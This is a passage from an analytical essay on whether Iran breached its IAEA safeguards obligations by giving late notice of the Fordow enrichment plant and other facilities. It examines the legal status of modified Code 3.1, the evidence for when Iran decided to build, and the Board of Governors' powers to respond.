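If all four are true, modified Code 3.1 was still in force on 30 March 2007, despite what Iran had written the day before. Iran's remark about ratification is an objection to the 2003 change. An American law professor makes the more radical objection that the Subsidiary Arrangements were never binding.

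### Whether the Subsidiary Arrangements bind

Daniel Joyner's 2010 commentary, *The Qom Enrichment Facility*, accepts that if the Subsidiary Arrangements are a treaty, the Legal Adviser's view broadly fits the Vienna Convention and Iran could not normally end or suspend them alone. But Joyner doubts that they are a treaty. States often make agreements that they do not mean to be legally binding, especially on technical matters that are likely to change, and he thinks the Subsidiary Arrangements are one of these.

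Joyner judges whether an agreement is binding by what the parties intended, as shown by the way they made it. The safeguards agreement entered into force only when Iran notified the IAEA that it had met its "statutory and constitutional requirements", and under Article 24 an amendment must follow the same procedure. For the Subsidiary Arrangements, Article 39 requires only agreement between the government and the IAEA, and Article 40 refers to their entry into force without setting a procedure. Joyner infers that Iran did not mean the Subsidiary Arrangements to be binding, since its negotiators knew that Article 77 of the constitution required parliament to approve international agreements. He adds that "arrangement" is a common name for non-binding deals, though he doesn't claim that the name is decisive.

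Iran concluded its safeguards agreement in 1974, but the constitution that Joyner quotes dates from 1979, after the revolution. This weakens the inference about the negotiators without defeating it, because the monarchy's constitution also gave parliament a role in approving treaties. The wording of Article 39 is still poor evidence of what Iran in particular intended, because it comes from the model that the IAEA uses for every state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement.

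Joyner also leaves out the half of Article 42 that says the time limits for new facilities "shall be specified in the Subsidiary Arrangements". He writes that if the Subsidiary Arrangements are not binding, Iran's only duty is the one in the rest of that sentence, to provide design information "as early as possible" before nuclear material arrives. Everyone, including Joyner, agrees that Article 42 binds Iran. It would be odd for a binding article to require that a deadline be set in the Subsidiary Arrangements if the state were then free to ignore that deadline.

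Joyner was replying to James Acton, a nonproliferation specialist who had argued that the modified code bound Iran. Andreas Persbo, a lawyer who then ran VERTIC, a London treaty-verification organization, joined the exchange in March 2010. In *Acton vs Joyner*, Persbo (2010) regards the Subsidiary Arrangements as "part and parcel" of the safeguards agreement and thinks the agreement would mean little without them. He points out that the agreement refers to them repeatedly and that they enter into force, as contracts do. He is more cautious than Acton about the outcome, and calls it debatable whether Iran had kept its agreement with the IAEA.

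Christopher Ford, a former American nonproliferation official, develops the same argument in much more detail in *Iran, Nonproliferation, and the IAEA* (2012). He lists the matters that the safeguards agreement leaves to the Subsidiary Arrangements, including the records each plant must keep, the size of a loss that the state must report, where inspectors may put cameras and seals, and which points they may access. His best example is Article 60, under which Iran must report in English, French, Russian or Spanish "except as otherwise specified in the Subsidiary Arrangements". The arrangements can therefore release Iran from a treaty duty, which Ford finds hard to reconcile with the idea that they are mere guidelines.

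Ford also responds to the point about parliament, arguing that when Iran ratified the safeguards agreement, it approved the procedure in Article 39 for making and changing the detailed rules. Similarly, when a parliament passes a law that lets a minister set technical standards, the minister can revise them without a new vote each time.

Persbo and Ford go too far, though, when they suggest that the safeguards agreement would not work without binding Subsidiary Arrangements, because the drafters planned for a period without any. Article 40 lets the IAEA begin applying safeguards to the material on its inventory before the arrangements are in force. Until the strategic points are settled, Article 76 gives inspectors access to any location where Iran's initial report or an inspection shows nuclear material. For Iran, this period lasted about two years, from 1974 to 1976, although the agreement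 set a target of 90 days. The case that the arrangements are binding therefore has to rest mainly on the agreement's wording, above all on Article 42.

Article 76 restricts routine inspections to the agreed strategic points, which protects Iranian operators from inspectors who want to look elsewhere. If Joyner were right and the arrangements were only guidelines, Iran could not insist on that restriction.

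Iran couldn't return to the 180-day rule under Joyner's reading either. That rule comes from the 1976 arrangements, which would be as non-binding as the 2003 change. Iran would still have to report a new plant "as early as possible", and a government that has been building one for two years could certainly have reported it sooner. Joyner thinks Iran met this standard at Fordow because no nuclear material had arrived there. That is a generous reading of the phrase, although the long acceptance of the 180-day rule gives it some support. Iran has never taken Joyner's position. As Ford observes, it seems to accept that the 1976 version binds it, and Iran and the IAEA adopted that version in the same way as the 2003 change, which Iran rejects.

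### Whether the 2003 change needed parliament

Acton (2009), in *Iran Violated International Obligations on Qom Facility*, dismisses the ratification argument as absurd. He writes that Iran never asked its parliament to ratify the original Subsidiary Arrangements of 1976, and that no other state does so. If ratification were necessary, neither the 180-day rule nor the modified code would be valid.

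Sahimi's account of the constitution offers a partial answer to Acton's comparison with 1976. The 1976 arrangements predate the revolution, so Iran could argue that they were valid under the old constitution and that the 2003 change had to satisfy the new one. Sahimi doesn't quite make this argument, because he is defending Iran against the claim that parliament had not ratified the safeguards agreement. Acton says that it had.

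It does not weaken Acton's other example, that Iran kept changing its arrangements after the revolution without going to parliament. As the Natanz plant grew, Iran agreed to stricter safeguards there, and Acton writes that these required changes in the Subsidiary Arrangements. On 22 March 2007, for example, three days before the cabinet decision, Iran accepted a new safeguards approach for the main Natanz plant that included unannounced inspections. Inspectors carried out the first of these on 13 May, six weeks after Iran had suspended the modified code for lack of ratification. ElBaradei did not say whether the new approach amended the Subsidiary Arrangements, so this case supports Acton less firmly than his general statement about Natanz does.

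The IAEA template's clause on amendment by exchange of notes fits Acton's view. The template does not mention ratification, and because the notes themselves set the date, it supplies the procedure for entry into force that Joyner found missing from Article 40. The page with this clause is dated 12 March 1974, two years before Iran's own arrangements took effect, so Iran's text very probably contains the same clause, although states can negotiate departures from the template.

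The events of February 2003 look like an exchange of this kind. The IAEA had proposed the change, Iran accepted it in writing on the 26th, and ElBaradei counted the new text as in force from that date. Under Article 13 of the Vienna Convention, states can bind themselves by exchanging documents, without ratification, if they intend to do so. The convention covers only treaties between states, and the IAEA is an organization, but a parallel 1986 convention on treaties with organizations has much the same rules.

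Iran could still argue that its officials had no authority to accept the change without parliament, but the Vienna Convention makes this argument hard to win. Under Article 27, a state cannot use its own law to excuse its failure to perform a treaty. Article 46 allows one exception, when the breach of a domestic rule on making treaties was obvious to the other side and the rule was of fundamental importance. Article 77 of Iran's constitution is probably important enough. But the IAEA had little reason to suspect a breach in February 2003, because the safeguards agreement allowed both sides to change the arrangements by simple agreement.

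Iran's case would be strong if its 2003 letter itself accepted the change subject to ratification, because the IAEA would then have known that Iran was not yet fully committed. ElBaradei's report of June 2003 is evidence against such a condition. So is the difference between how the IAEA describes modified Code 3.1 and how it describes the Additional Protocol, which Iran never ratified. The IAEA (2025) states that Iran applied the protocol "voluntarily" until February 2006, whereas its reports of 2003 and 2007 described modified Code 3.1 as a change that Iran had accepted and that was in force. Sahimi treats the two instruments alike, but the agreements with the Europeans that he cites as proof of voluntary application concern only the protocol.

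A voluntary commitment can still be binding, as a lease is. The Board could not impose the early deadline in 1992, so in one sense every state that accepted it did so voluntarily. Sahimi concedes that if Iran decided to build Fordow between February 2003 and March 2007, it violated its obligations by not reporting the decision. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that nothing bound Iran until parliament voted.

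### Whether Iran could change or suspend the code alone

ElBaradei's reading of Article 39 goes slightly beyond its words. Under the article, the Subsidiary Arrangements "may be extended or changed by agreement" without amending the safeguards agreement. The article's main purpose is to spare both sides the full amendment procedure. It doesn't contain the word "only" and, read alone, doesn't expressly forbid one side from changing the arrangements without the other's agreement.

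The safeguards agreement hardly needs to say that Iran can't change the rule alone, because an agreement between two parties would mean very little if either could rewrite it by letter. The agreement also specifies where Iran may decide alone. Under Article 9, for example, Iran can reject a particular inspector at any time, and the IAEA must then propose someone else. No article gives Iran a similar power over deadlines. The template also supports this reading, since it calls for an exchange of notes that records agreement, and the IAEA responded to Iran's letter by asking it to reconsider.

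Iran chose the word "suspended", perhaps because it sounds milder than "changed". Article 23 of the safeguards agreement suspends the IAEA's safeguards in Iran under older agreements while the present one is in force. The agreement has no such clause for the Subsidiary Arrangements, though its drafters evidently knew how to write one.

Under Article 76, if Iran concludes that "unusual circumstances" require longer limits on inspectors' access, Iran and the IAEA must promptly make arrangements so that the IAEA can still do its work. The clause covers access, not early notice, so Iran could not have used it directly to withhold the location of a new plant. But it suggests how the drafters expected a government to handle a threat of attack. Iran could have asked for tighter handling of the first notice, for instance by using its right under Article 8 to show sensitive designs to inspectors in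 Iran.

When an agreement does not cover withdrawal, the Vienna Convention's general rules apply, and they mostly favor the IAEA. Under Article 57, one party may suspend a treaty if the treaty allows it or all the parties consent. Under Article 56, a party may leave a treaty that has no exit clause only if the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies it, and the party must give at least 12 months' notice. An Iranian lawyer could argue that technical arrangements are the kind of agreement a state may leave. Even then, the notice period would have kept Iran bound by the modified code until the end of March 2008, but Iran treated its suspension as immediate.

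Iran's best argument for suspension may be that the IAEA seriously breached the safeguards agreement. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, a serious breach by one party to a bilateral treaty entitles the other to suspend it in whole or in part. Soltanieh accused the IAEA of failing "systematically and repeatedly" to protect sensitive information, which, if true, would breach Article 5 of the safeguards agreement. In the published passages of his letter, however, he gave this as a practical reason for sharing less, not as a breach that entitled Iran to suspend the code. To succeed, Iran would have to show that the leaks came from the IAEA and that they defeated a central purpose of the agreement. A tribunal under Article 22 could have ruled on that, but none has.

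The claim that the Security Council's resolutions were illegal is a weaker ground. If they were, Iran might be free to ignore what they ordered. But Iran owed early notice under an agreement with the IAEA. The Council had not imposed it in 2007 and was not a party to the agreement. The Board's decision to refer the case was at least an act of the IAEA, so Iran could call it a breach by the other side. But the Board had found Iran in non-compliance five months earlier, and the statute provides for reporting such cases to the Council. Ford thinks the Board broke the statute by waiting so long to do so.

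### The documents that could settle it

Most of the IAEA's argument can be checked against the safeguards agreement, and that part holds up well. Article 42 makes it very hard to treat the deadline as a guideline, and nothing in the agreement supports a unilateral change or suspension. The weakest part of the argument is the claim that the 2003 change took full effect, because it depends on letters that outsiders have seen only in fragments. Joyner wrote in 2010 that outside observers probably could not reach a final verdict without Iran's Subsidiary Arrangements and the letters of 1976, 2003 and 2007, none of which were public at the time.

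Iran's letter of 26 February 2003 matters most. If the letter accepts the new text unconditionally, Iran's ratification argument is close to hopeless. If it mentions parliament, ElBaradei's claim that the new text was in force from that day would be in doubt, and Iran would have a reasonable case that it had only been applying the code provisionally. The IAEA's own proposal is also relevant, because the meaning of Iran's acceptance depends largely on what the IAEA offered.

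The General Part of Iran's 1976 arrangements would show whether Iran agreed to the template's clause on exchanges of notes. The two letters of March 2007, which the IAEA reproduced for the Board in GOV/INF/2007/8, would show whether Iran claimed a right to suspend because of the alleged leaks. Iran could also produce any changes to its arrangements that it sent to parliament after 1979. Even one vote on such a change would weaken Acton's claim that Iran regularly changed the arrangements without asking parliament.

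Iran had some obligations under the modified code whether or not it could return to the 180-day rule on its own. If it decided to build Fordow before it tried to leave the modified code on 29 March 2007, as American officials maintained, it already owed the IAEA notice. In June 2010 the Security Council also ordered Iran to apply the modified code, as the United Nations (2013) records.

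## When a decision to build has been taken

If Iran decided to build Fordow before it tried to leave modified Code 3.1 on 29 March 2007, it broke the code even under its own legal theory. The date of that decision is hard to establish because Iranian officials made it in private. The 180-day rule avoids this difficulty because it counts back from the arrival of nuclear material, which inspectors can observe.

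### Five events that could count

In a large project, at least five events could pass for the decision to build:

1. Political approval, when a cabinet, a minister or the head of an agency resolves that the country will have the plant.
2. Site allocation, when the government assigns a particular place to it.
3. The design contract, when the agency hires engineers to draw it.
4. Authorization, when a regulator or ministry formally permits construction.
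5. Groundbreaking, when workers start to dig.

The code's "decision to construct" most naturally means political approval, and its "decision to authorize" means the formal permit. The Board's 1992 text places the decision well before construction, so groundbreaking is too late to count as the decision. In Arms Control Wonk's *Qom, In The Basement* (2009), the American arms control analyst Joshua Pollack quotes a senior White House official who wrongly said Iran had to declare plants "as soon as they begin construction".

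It is harder to tell whether allocating a site or signing a design contract shows that a decision has been taken. Under the code, the first notice comes before the updates on early design work, so its drafters evidently expected the decision to come before most of that work. But governments also pay for studies before they commit to a plant, as Australia did before it committed to its submarines. A design contract is good evidence of a decision if the engineers are designing one specific plant rather than comparing options.

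Outsiders can photograph groundbreaking from space, but they have almost no way of seeing political approval.

### How Fordow came to light

On 21 September 2009 Iran wrote to the IAEA that it "has decided to construct a new pilot fuel enrichment plant", but it said in the same letter that the infrastructure was in place and the plant was already under construction. Four days later the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced that Iran had been building a secret enrichment plant near Qom.

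Their intelligence services had taken years to reach that conclusion. Albright, Pabian and Stricker (2019), in *The Fordow Enrichment Plant, aka Al Ghadir*, report that these three countries and Israel had long known about the site but could not agree on what it was for. In late 2007, one of them became more suspicious after seeing work in satellite images. The four became confident only in early 2009, when they had information that workers were installing the pipes and measuring equipment that centrifuges need. In this account, Iran wrote its letter because it had realized the plant was no longer secret.

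On 25 September the IAEA asked for details and access. On 4 October Iran agreed to a visit, and on 18 October it sent a preliminary design information questionnaire. Inspectors spent 26 and 27 October at the site, a tunnel complex about 20 kilometers north of Qom. They found a plant designed for about 3,000 centrifuges in 16 cascades, or groups of centrifuges piped together. The centrifuges had not arrived, but their mounting pads, much of the piping and the electrical cabinets were in place. The IAEA told its Board in November that the plant matched Iran's questionnaire and was at an advanced stage of construction.

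Inspectors could not learn what Iran had originally meant to build by checking the site against a questionnaire written that month. According to Albright and his co-authors, workers in one of the two centrifuge halls were tearing out piping and cutting away rock when the inspectors arrived. Iran said it had forgotten to paint the ceiling and needed larger ovens for heating the uranium. Some inspectors suspected that it was removing a piping layout for making weapon-grade uranium, but this suspicion does not appear in the IAEA's public report. If Iran had sent drawings when it started building, inspectors could have compared them with the pipes.

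### Iran's account

Iran gave its version of the chronology in a letter of 28 October 2009. Iran wrote that as threats of military attack grew, it had set up "contingency centers for various organizations and activities". Natanz, its main enrichment site, was among the threatened targets, so the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran, which runs the civilian nuclear program, asked for one of these centers to house a backup plant. It made the request to the Passive Defence Organization, which protects installations against attack. The Atomic Energy Organization received Fordow in the second half of 2007, and construction of the enrichment plant then began.

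All this would have happened after 29 March 2007. On Iran's legal theory, only the 180-day rule applied by then, and Iran had more than met it. But Iran had given a different date about a month earlier. Global Issues' *New Doubt Cast on U.S. Claim Qom Plant is Illicit* (2009) reports that Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of the Atomic Energy Organization, told a press conference that construction started in 2008. Salehi may have misremembered, but the discrepancy is a reason not to rely on either date without documents.

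A bigger problem is Iran's statement in the letter that the Atomic Energy Organization had requested a site "for the purpose of [a] contingency enrichment plant". Someone must have decided on a backup enrichment plant before the organization made that request. Political approval therefore came before the second half of 2007, when the site was allocated and construction started. If the organization received the tunnel on 1 July 2007, the earliest date that fits Iran's account, a request made just over three months earlier would fall before 29 March.

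In December 2009 Iran again wrote that the location "was selected" in the second half of 2007. The IAEA replied two weeks later that this did not fully answer its question about when Iran had decided to build a third enrichment plant. It asked again for design documents in January 2010 and had received no response by the time of its February report. In November 2011 the IAEA told the Board that Iran had given some clarification about when it made the decision, but that the agency still needed more.

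### What the images and the informants add

Satellite images can show when work at a site started, stopped and resumed. The IAEA told Iran in October 2009 that commercial images showed construction at Fordow between 2002 and 2004, and again from 2006 onward.

Paul Brannan, an analyst at the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, used satellite images to narrow down when construction took place. *Satellite Imagery Narrows Qom Enrichment Facility Construction Start Date* (Brannan, 2009) reports that there were no tunnel entrances in February 2000. By June 2004 there were two covered entrances and a pile of excavated earth, and the site looked much the same in March 2005 and January 2006. In mid-June 2007 large amounts of building material lay beside the entrances. *New Satellite Image Further Narrows Fordow Construction Start Date* (Brannan, 2009)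 adds an image from 10 June 2006 that shows no construction activity, which puts the restart between then and mid-June 2007.

That year includes 29 March 2007, so Brannan's images alone do not show whether work resumed before or after Iran tried to leave the code. They are evidence against Iran's claim that construction began in the second half of 2007. Judging by the amount of material on the ground, Brannan thinks work had started at least several weeks, and possibly months, before the June 2007 image. The IAEA's statement that activity resumed in 2006, combined with Brannan's June 2006 image, places the restart in the second half of 2006, when Iran was still applying the modified code.

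Iran can reply that the workers were still building a general shelter. Overhead photographs cannot disprove this, because tunnels for centrifuges and for a command post look much alike until the equipment arrives. But if the material in the June image was for the enrichment plant, Iran's legal position holds only if it decided on the plant, planned it and supplied the site within about eighty days of 29 March. That would be very fast for a plant with 3,000 centrifuges. Under Code 3.1.4, a plant under construction by mid-June 2007 would normally have needed a full questionnaire by mid-December 2006.

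Several governments also told the IAEA that design work on the plant had begun in 2006. In February 2010, the IAEA described 2006 as "a time when Iran itself accepts that it was bound" by the modified code, and treated the design work as evidence that notice was already due. The governments had given the IAEA detailed information on the plant's design, and inspectors found that it matched what they saw. This makes the governments more credible, but they could know the plant's layout and still be wrong about when it was designed. They have not published their evidence for the date.

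The public evidence from 2009 makes it more likely than not that Iran had decided before 29 March 2007 to build an enrichment plant at Fordow. It does not prove this, because nobody outside Iran has produced an Iranian document dated 2006 or early 2007 about such a plant.

### The seized archive

In early 2018 Israeli agents took a large collection of nuclear documents from Tehran. Albright and his co-authors examined some of them and heard Israeli officials describe others. They conclude that Fordow began as a military project called Al Ghadir, meant to produce weapon-grade uranium for one or two bombs a year.

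One document, a project schedule from about 2002, gives a start date of 23 September 2001 and a finish date of 18 March 2004 for a centrifuge plant, and records that none of the work had yet been done. Other documents include drawings of a tunnel with a 250-meter hall and entrances that line up with those at Fordow. They also include several layouts for fitting cascades into the hall, which a general-purpose shelter would not need. If the documents are genuine, Iran's statement that it chose an existing shelter in 2007 leaves out earlier plans to put centrifuges there.

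The archive is limited evidence of when Iran decided to build the plant. Israeli officials chose which papers to show and estimated the age of some of them. One paper, an order for the Defense Ministry to take over enrichment to more than 90 percent, is an undated draft. The archive also contains nothing about the site from after Iran reorganized its weapons program in 2003, and satellite images show little progress there in 2004 and 2005. The military may have started a plant and abandoned it, and the civilian organization may have made a new decision to build years later. Modified Code 3.1 does not specify whether restarting a project under a new owner counts as a new decision.

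A cascade drawing that an unnamed government dates to 2007 shows a layout for low-enriched uranium, which gives some support to the idea of a later, civilian decision. Albright and his colleagues suspect that Iran may have prepared the drawing as a cover story, which is possible, but they offer no direct evidence. Iran says it only ever designed the plant for low-enriched uranium.

A decision in 2002 would also undercut Iran's explanation that it wanted a backup because Natanz was under threat. Ford points out in *More Iranian Safeguards Violations* (2009) that Natanz only became public in August 2002, and that before then Iran had no reason to think anyone knew about it.

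### When notice on Fordow was due

Nuclear material first entered Fordow on 17 October 2011, when Iran brought in two cylinders of uranium from Natanz. The 180-day deadline therefore fell on 20 April 2011, whenever Iran had decided to build the plant. Under the modified code the deadline depends on the decision:

| Date of the decision | Main evidence | First notice due under modified Code 3.1 | Delay by 21 September 2009 | Due under the 180-day rule |
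|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 2002 | Schedule and drawings in the seized archive | 26 February 2003, when Iran accepted the code | About six and a half years | 20 April 2011 |
| 2006 | Governments' information on design work, satellite images | 2006 | About 33 to 45 months | 20 April 2011 |
| Second half of 2007 | Iran's letters | Second half of 2007 | About 21 to 27 months | 20 April 2011 |

A decision in 2002, the earliest date, would have come before Iran accepted the modified code, so Iran did not yet have a duty to report it at once. The table is based on the assumption that Iran owed information about an unfinished plant from the day it accepted the code, because the code also covers the later design and construction phases. Iran could argue that a deadline cannot apply to a decision made before the deadline existed. A 2006 date is simpler for the IAEA to use because it falls well within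 the four years in which Iran applied the code.

Under the 180-day rule, Iran's letter of September 2009 came 19 months early, but Iran later changed its plans for the plant. It first declared that Fordow would enrich uranium up to 5 percent, added research in September 2010, and changed the planned level to 20 percent in June 2011. The questionnaire that described this final use arrived only about four months before the uranium did. Read strictly, even the 180-day rule would have required that description by April 2011.

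### Darkhovin, where officials announced the plan

Iranian officials had said publicly that the government had decided to build a nuclear power plant at Darkhovin, in southwestern Iran. The IAEA asked for preliminary design information in December 2007 and received it 21 months later. In March 2009, before the information arrived, the IAEA's Legal Adviser cited the officials' statements as showing that Iran had made the decision, and concluded that Iran was required to provide the information.

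On 22 September 2009, the day after the Fordow letter, Iran sent the IAEA information about a 360-megawatt reactor, with construction to start in 2011 and commissioning in 2015. Iran said it was providing the information to cooperate and was not obliged to do so. Under Iran's legal theory, the 180-day deadline for a reactor due in 2015 was still years away. The IAEA replied that the information was late under the modified code, and Ford counts this as a second violation alongside Fordow.

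Public statements are useful evidence because a government can hardly object when the IAEA takes its officials at their word. But a statement shows only that the decision had been made by then, and the Legal Adviser dated neither the statements nor the decision. The missing dates did not matter on the IAEA's theory, because the code had applied the whole time and Iran had plainly reported nothing by March 2009. The IAEA would have needed an announcement from before 29 March 2007 to prove a violation on Iran's theory.

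Relying on announcements also gives states an incentive to keep their plans quiet. Iran talked openly about Darkhovin, so the IAEA could ask about it within months of Iran's attempt to leave the code. Iran kept quiet about Fordow, which was much more worrying, and the IAEA didn't ask about it until 2009.

### Ten plants without addresses

In late 2009 Iran announced that it would build ten more enrichment plants. It had reportedly chosen the locations of five, but it did not name them. On 2 December the IAEA asked whether this was true and, if Iran had decided to build the plants, requested information on their design and schedule. Iran replied on 17 December that it had returned to the 180-day rule and would provide information "if necessary".

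In August 2010 the Atomic Energy Organization said it had selected sites and would start building at one of them around March 2011. In August 2011 its new head, Fereydoun Abbasi, reportedly said that Iran needed no new enrichment plants for two years. When the IAEA kept asking for information, Iran answered that it would provide it in "due time".

Iran finally agreed in a joint statement with the IAEA (2013) to clarify the matter. In a letter of 18 January 2014, which the IAEA reported on the next month, Iran wrote that preliminary site selection for five plants had started but had not been "finalized", and that better centrifuges had given it more flexibility over timing. This is hard to reconcile with the 2009 reports that Iran had already decided on five locations. Either Iranian officials had exaggerated, or Iran dropped a real plan and later understated how far it had advanced.

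In February 2010 the IAEA listed Darkhovin and Fordow as cases of late notice, but it only asked questions about the ten plants Iran had announced. The Darkhovin approach, applied literally, would have covered those plants too, because officials had said that Iran would build them. The IAEA was probably right to be more careful. Iran announced the ten plants, at unnamed places, soon after the Board had criticized it over Fordow. The announcement may have been mostly defiance, and the agency had no site to compare it with.

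### Tunnels with no declared purpose

In Arms Control Wonk's *Finding Iran's Next Centrifuge Site* (2010), Pollack argued that the announcements had a more practical use. Iran could dig tunnels for years, regard each one as "general-purpose", and only later allocate one to the Atomic Energy Organization. If someone then caught Iran installing centrifuge equipment, it could cite its earlier announcements and say that the 180-day deadline had not yet passed. Meanwhile, foreign intelligence services would have to watch many tunnels, most of them empty.

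That same month, for example, an Iranian opposition figure, Alireza Jafarzadeh, said that Iran was hiding an enrichment plant in a tunnel near Qazvin, and the Atomic Energy Organization denied it. An American official told Reuters that the United States had known about the site for years and had "no reason at this point to think it's nuclear". The official added that the site's final purpose was still somewhat unclear, which was not unusual for an unfinished project. Iran itself may not have decided the purpose by then.

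Part of Pollack's argument depends on Iran's return to the 180-day rule and doesn't hold if the modified code applies. The tunnel problem remains, because a military tunnel with no nuclear purpose is not a nuclear facility, and a state can finish the excavation before it owes anyone notice. Iran has enough military tunnels that it could plausibly say a nuclear site began as one. Brannan told a reporter in 2009 that the Iranian military had "hundreds" of them, and his institute thought at the time that Fordow had probably begun as one. Albright's study, from the same institute ten years later, rejected that view.

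Still, digging in advance saves a state only some of the time it needs to build a plant. Even by Iran's dates, about four years passed between the allocation of the Fordow tunnel and the arrival of uranium. If Iran had reported the plant when it allocated the tunnel, the IAEA would have had far more than 180 days to prepare. It would still have lost the earlier period, which may go back to 2002, and the chance to see the tunnels before anyone lined them.

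The greater danger is that a state plans an enrichment plant in detail and then claims it has not decided to build because it has not yet assigned the plant a tunnel. The wording of the code gives little support for this claim, since it does not make the decision depend on a final site. A state that has designed cascades to fit a particular hall has, in practice, decided to use that hall for enrichment.

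The same question could come up again at Kuh-e Kolang Gaz La, or Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex south of Natanz. According to L'Orient Today's *Work allegedly underway at mysterious underground site in Iran*, Iran announced plans for the site in 2020 that included a centrifuge assembly plant, and it has expanded construction since Israel and the United States struck Natanz in June 2025. Code 3.1 does not cover an assembly plant. But if Iran decided to enrich uranium at the site, the modified code would require it to notify the IAEA at once, even though the tunnels might look no different from above.

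### Evidence that can date a decision

To show a violation at Fordow on Iran's own theory, the IAEA only needs to prove that Iran had decided to build the plant by 29 March 2007, not the exact day it decided. A contract for centrifuge piping signed in February 2007 would be enough. So would a budget line for a third enrichment plant or a cascade drawing from that winter, provided it was for this project and not for a feasibility study. The minutes of the meeting that approved the plant would be stronger evidence, but they are the easiest document for a government to withhold.

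The IAEA asked for evidence of this kind soon after its first visit. It wanted to interview the project manager and the people responsible for the design, and to see original engineering drawings. Later it asked for access to the companies involved. Company records, such as invoices and delivery notes, are useful because a government that wanted to change the date would have to alter all of them consistently. A single drawing handed over by the government is much weaker evidence, as the argument over the 2007 cascade layout shows.

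The IAEA also asked Iran about decisions directly. In October 2009, Iran told the agency that it had no other undeclared nuclear facilities under construction or in operation. This did not cover plants that Iran had approved but not started building, so on 6 November the IAEA asked it to confirm that it had not decided to construct, or to authorize construction of, any other facility. Iran answered that it would inform the agency "on the existence of any other nuclear facility" in accordance with its safeguards agreement. That promise also left out plants that Iran had only decided to build. A written statement that it had made no such decision would have given the IAEA a dated record to compare with any contract or drawing that turned up later, though it would not have revealed a hidden project.

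## What the IAEA can do when notice comes late

Once the IAEA has evidence that a state gave notice late, it still has to decide how serious the lateness is. Commentators on Iran often use "violation", "breach" and "non-compliance" as if they were the same, but they can refer to three different judgments:

- A state acts inconsistently with its Subsidiary Arrangements when it misses a deadline or skips a procedure in those detailed rules.
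- A state breaches its safeguards agreement when it fails to do something that the agreement itself requires.
- A state is formally in non-compliance when the Board of Governors finds that it is, which normally leads to a report to the Security Council.

The Secretariat can conclude that a state has missed a deadline or broken its agreement, but only the Board can make the formal finding. The Board doesn't always make one, even when the Secretariat has reported serious failures.

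### The Legal Adviser's statement of March 2009

In March 2009, six months before Fordow became public, the IAEA's Legal Adviser told the Board how the Secretariat legally classified Iran's conduct. He covered Iran's refusal to apply modified Code 3.1, the missing design information for the planned power plant at Darkhovin, and the refusal to let inspectors into the IR-40, the heavy-water reactor Iran was building at Arak.

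Articles 8 and 42 of Iran's safeguards agreement require it to provide design information, and modified Code 3.1, which Iran accepted in 2003, sets the deadline. The IAEA held that Iran could not suspend the code unilaterally, so it still applied. Iran had sent no updated design information for the Arak reactor and none at all for Darkhovin. The IAEA's Legal Adviser concluded that this was inconsistent with the Subsidiary Arrangements.

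But he wrote that it was "difficult to conclude" that following the old rule was in itself a breach of the safeguards agreement. Article 42 is broadly phrased, and the IAEA had accepted the 180-day rule as satisfying it for some 22 years before 1992. If the old rule broke Article 42, the IAEA had been approving breaches by every state that followed it. He added that many states still had no duty like the one in the modified code, including 27 NPT members without a safeguards agreement in force and more than 60 states with an older form of the small quantities protocol, which suspends most safeguards procedures in countries with very little nuclear material.

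This reasoning shows that the 180-day rule is compatible with Article 42 for a state whose arrangements contain that rule, but Iran had agreed to a different one. Article 42 also provides that the Subsidiary Arrangements will set the time limits for new plants, and the Legal Adviser did not discuss that part. A state that ignores the agreed time limit is arguably ignoring Article 42 as well. The comparison with the 60 states is also weak because they had never accepted the earlier deadline.

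His conclusion was still reasonable given the facts he had: Iran had announced Darkhovin publicly and had not started building it. The words "in itself" also allowed for a harsher judgment if a state hid a plant.

He judged Iran's refusal to allow access to Arak more severely, finding it inconsistent with the safeguards agreement itself. Article 48 gives the IAEA a continuing right to check design information, regardless of how far construction has progressed or whether the plant holds nuclear material. Iran's return to the 180-day rule therefore did not excuse the refusal.

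The refusal also kept inspectors from making sure that builders were leaving no hidden route for removing material. The reactor was to have large hot cells, shielded rooms where operators can separate plutonium from used fuel.

The Legal Adviser wrote that visits to Arak also let the IAEA report on whether Iran had suspended its heavy-water work, as the Board and the Security Council had asked. Iran could object that inspectors were using a safeguards visit to enforce a Council order it considered illegal, but the IAEA's right under Article 48 exists whether or not a visit serves that second purpose. Iran later let inspectors in, and on 7 November 2009 the IAEA verified that construction was continuing.

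The Legal Adviser's reasoning gives states an incentive to hide a new reactor, because hiding it could be treated as less serious than declaring it and then refusing to let inspectors in. Refusing entry to a declared reactor goes against the state's safeguards agreement. If the state never declares the reactor, inspectors have no design information to verify, and the silence may count only as a failure under the Subsidiary Arrangements.

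### What the Board may do and what it must do

The statement ended by discussing the Board's power under Article 19 to report a state to the Security Council when the IAEA cannot rule out diversion. The Legal Adviser stressed that this is an option, and that the Board must first consider how much assurance the existing safeguards provide. In his view, "non-compliance" has only its ordinary meaning and does not oblige the Board to act.

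Article 19 is hard to apply to late notice because it concerns the diversion of nuclear material, and an unfinished plant usually contains none. In the November 2009 report that criticized Iran over Fordow, the IAEA also wrote that it continued to verify that Iran had not diverted its declared material. The late notice had reduced the agency's confidence that Iran had no other hidden plants, and that loss of confidence is harder to fit into the article's wording.

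The Board can also act under Article XII.C of the IAEA's statute, its founding treaty. Carlson explains in *Defining Noncompliance* that inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board. If the Board finds that non-compliance has occurred, it calls on the state to remedy it and reports it to the Security Council, the UN General Assembly and all IAEA members. Carlson, who then headed Australia's safeguards office, suggests that Article XII.C covers clear cases, such as a refusal to allow inspections, while Article 19 also covers cases where the evidence is inconclusive.

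Carlson and Ford both think the statute requires the Board to report non-compliance once it has found it. The Legal Adviser's statement is hard to reconcile with this reading, although he was right that the Board decides whether to make a finding. The Board's practice is closer to Carlson's and Ford's reading, but Carlson points out a large gap in the statute, which sets no time limit for reporting. After its 2005 finding, the Board waited five months to report Iran. When it made another finding in June 2025, it again delayed the report, which the UK government (2025) said the Board was required to make. It reported Iran in September 2026, according to *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (Murphy, 2026).

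Nobody has settled how serious a breach must be to count as non-compliance. Carlson argues that the Board should look for "actual or potential proliferation significance", since otherwise minor breaches would fill its agenda and the Security Council's. He would ask whether the state was producing material for weapons, whether there was a pattern of breaches, whether it obstructed inspectors, and what its record was. He would not require proof of a weapons program. In his view, if a state deliberately fails to declare nuclear material, the Board should initially presume that the purpose was not peaceful and require the state to show otherwise.

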